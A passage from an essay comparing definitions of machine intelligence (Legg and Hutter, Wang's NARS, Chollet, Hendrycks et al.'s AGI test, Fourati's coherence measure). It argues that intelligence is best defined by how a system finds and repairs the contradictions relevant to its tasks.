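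Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't require the agent to question its goals, because the rewards come from the environment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They suggest that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Loosemore's nanny would be highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition and much less so by this one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the choice of definition depends on people's values, including whether they want machines that can disagree with them about goals.

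Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The idea that intelligence is adaptation is older, and the mathematician I. J. Good mentioned it in *The First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Wang added the condition that knowledge and resources are insufficient, which means that an intelligent system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and must be ready for problems its makers did not foresee. It can't check all its beliefs against each other, so it will probably hold some that conflict. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, deals with a conflict when it happens to consider the conflicting beliefs together. If one belief about swans comes from eight white ones and another from two black ones, the program pools the evidence and concludes that 80 per cent of the swans it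 knows about are white. On this definition, contradictions are normal and dealing with them is part of intelligence.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His definition accounts for a system's initial knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how much the new tasks differ from earlier ones. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a card game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Coherence matters here only indirectly, because a program that applies a rule in some cases and fails to apply it in others has not fully acquired the skill.

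*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. The tasks cover ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

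Consistency between answers is not one of the ten abilities. Deduction is worth 2 per cent, and not making up facts is worth 4. Geography comes under social science, which is worth 2, so the assistant's contradiction about rivers might barely lower its score. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions, but as a precaution against models that have trained on the test. The memory tasks in their definition are more relevant to coherence. One is to keep applying a user's rules and corrections without a reminder. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a machine can't easily stay consistent with what it said an hour ago if it can't remember it.

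Omohundro and Marcus are among the co-authors, although they have very different expectations about coherence. They could agree on this definition partly because it doesn't specify how coherent an AGI would be.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average allows a machine to make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics. If a machine scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, its ordinary average is 50, but its geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, and its harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, is 18. Fourati averages over a range of means, from the ordinary one to the harmonic one. On Fourati's figures, this reduces GPT-5's score from 58 per cent to 24. A single zero would make many of these means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The choice of number is arbitrary, and the result depends partly on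 it. If the number were a thousand times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would double from 16 to about 32.

"Coherence" here means balance between abilities, so a machine that was equally mediocre at everything would count as perfectly coherent even if it constantly contradicted itself.

### The most defensible version

The original proposal can survive most of these objections if it defines intelligence by how a machine deals with contradictions rather than by whether it has any. An intelligent machine would then be one that finds and repairs the contradictions that matter to its tasks, within the time and computing power it has. This fits Minsky's view that what matters is how a thinker handles conflicts, and has much in common with Wang's definition.

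The proof checker can find a mistake but not repair it, and the thermostat can do neither. The assistant does well on the billing records, where it found and fixed its own mistake. Its contradiction about rivers doesn't count against it unless someone gives it a job that involves geography. Frege is harder to classify, because Russell found the contradiction and Frege's attempt to repair it didn't work. But Frege must have found and fixed many smaller mistakes before Russell's letter.

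This version still leaves out a lot. The machine that blames everything on damp could notice that a car it believes it has fixed won't start, but only if it checks. A machine could also keep its beliefs consistent but need a million examples to learn anything new, and Chollet would not call that machine very intelligent. An accounting program that compares two ledgers and corrects the differences meets the definition for its one task, so the definition also needs something like Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments. A machine that meets the definition could also have goals as bad as the nanny's.

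The phrase "the contradictions that matter" is the hardest part of the definition to make precise. Conflicting beliefs about the power station's valve obviously matter. But in the billing records, a one-penny difference between two totals might be a rounding error or the only sign that the program has charged thousands of customers twice. The machine has to decide whether to investigate the difference before it knows the cause. Judging this well takes a lot of intelligence, and the definition doesn't cover how a machine would do it.
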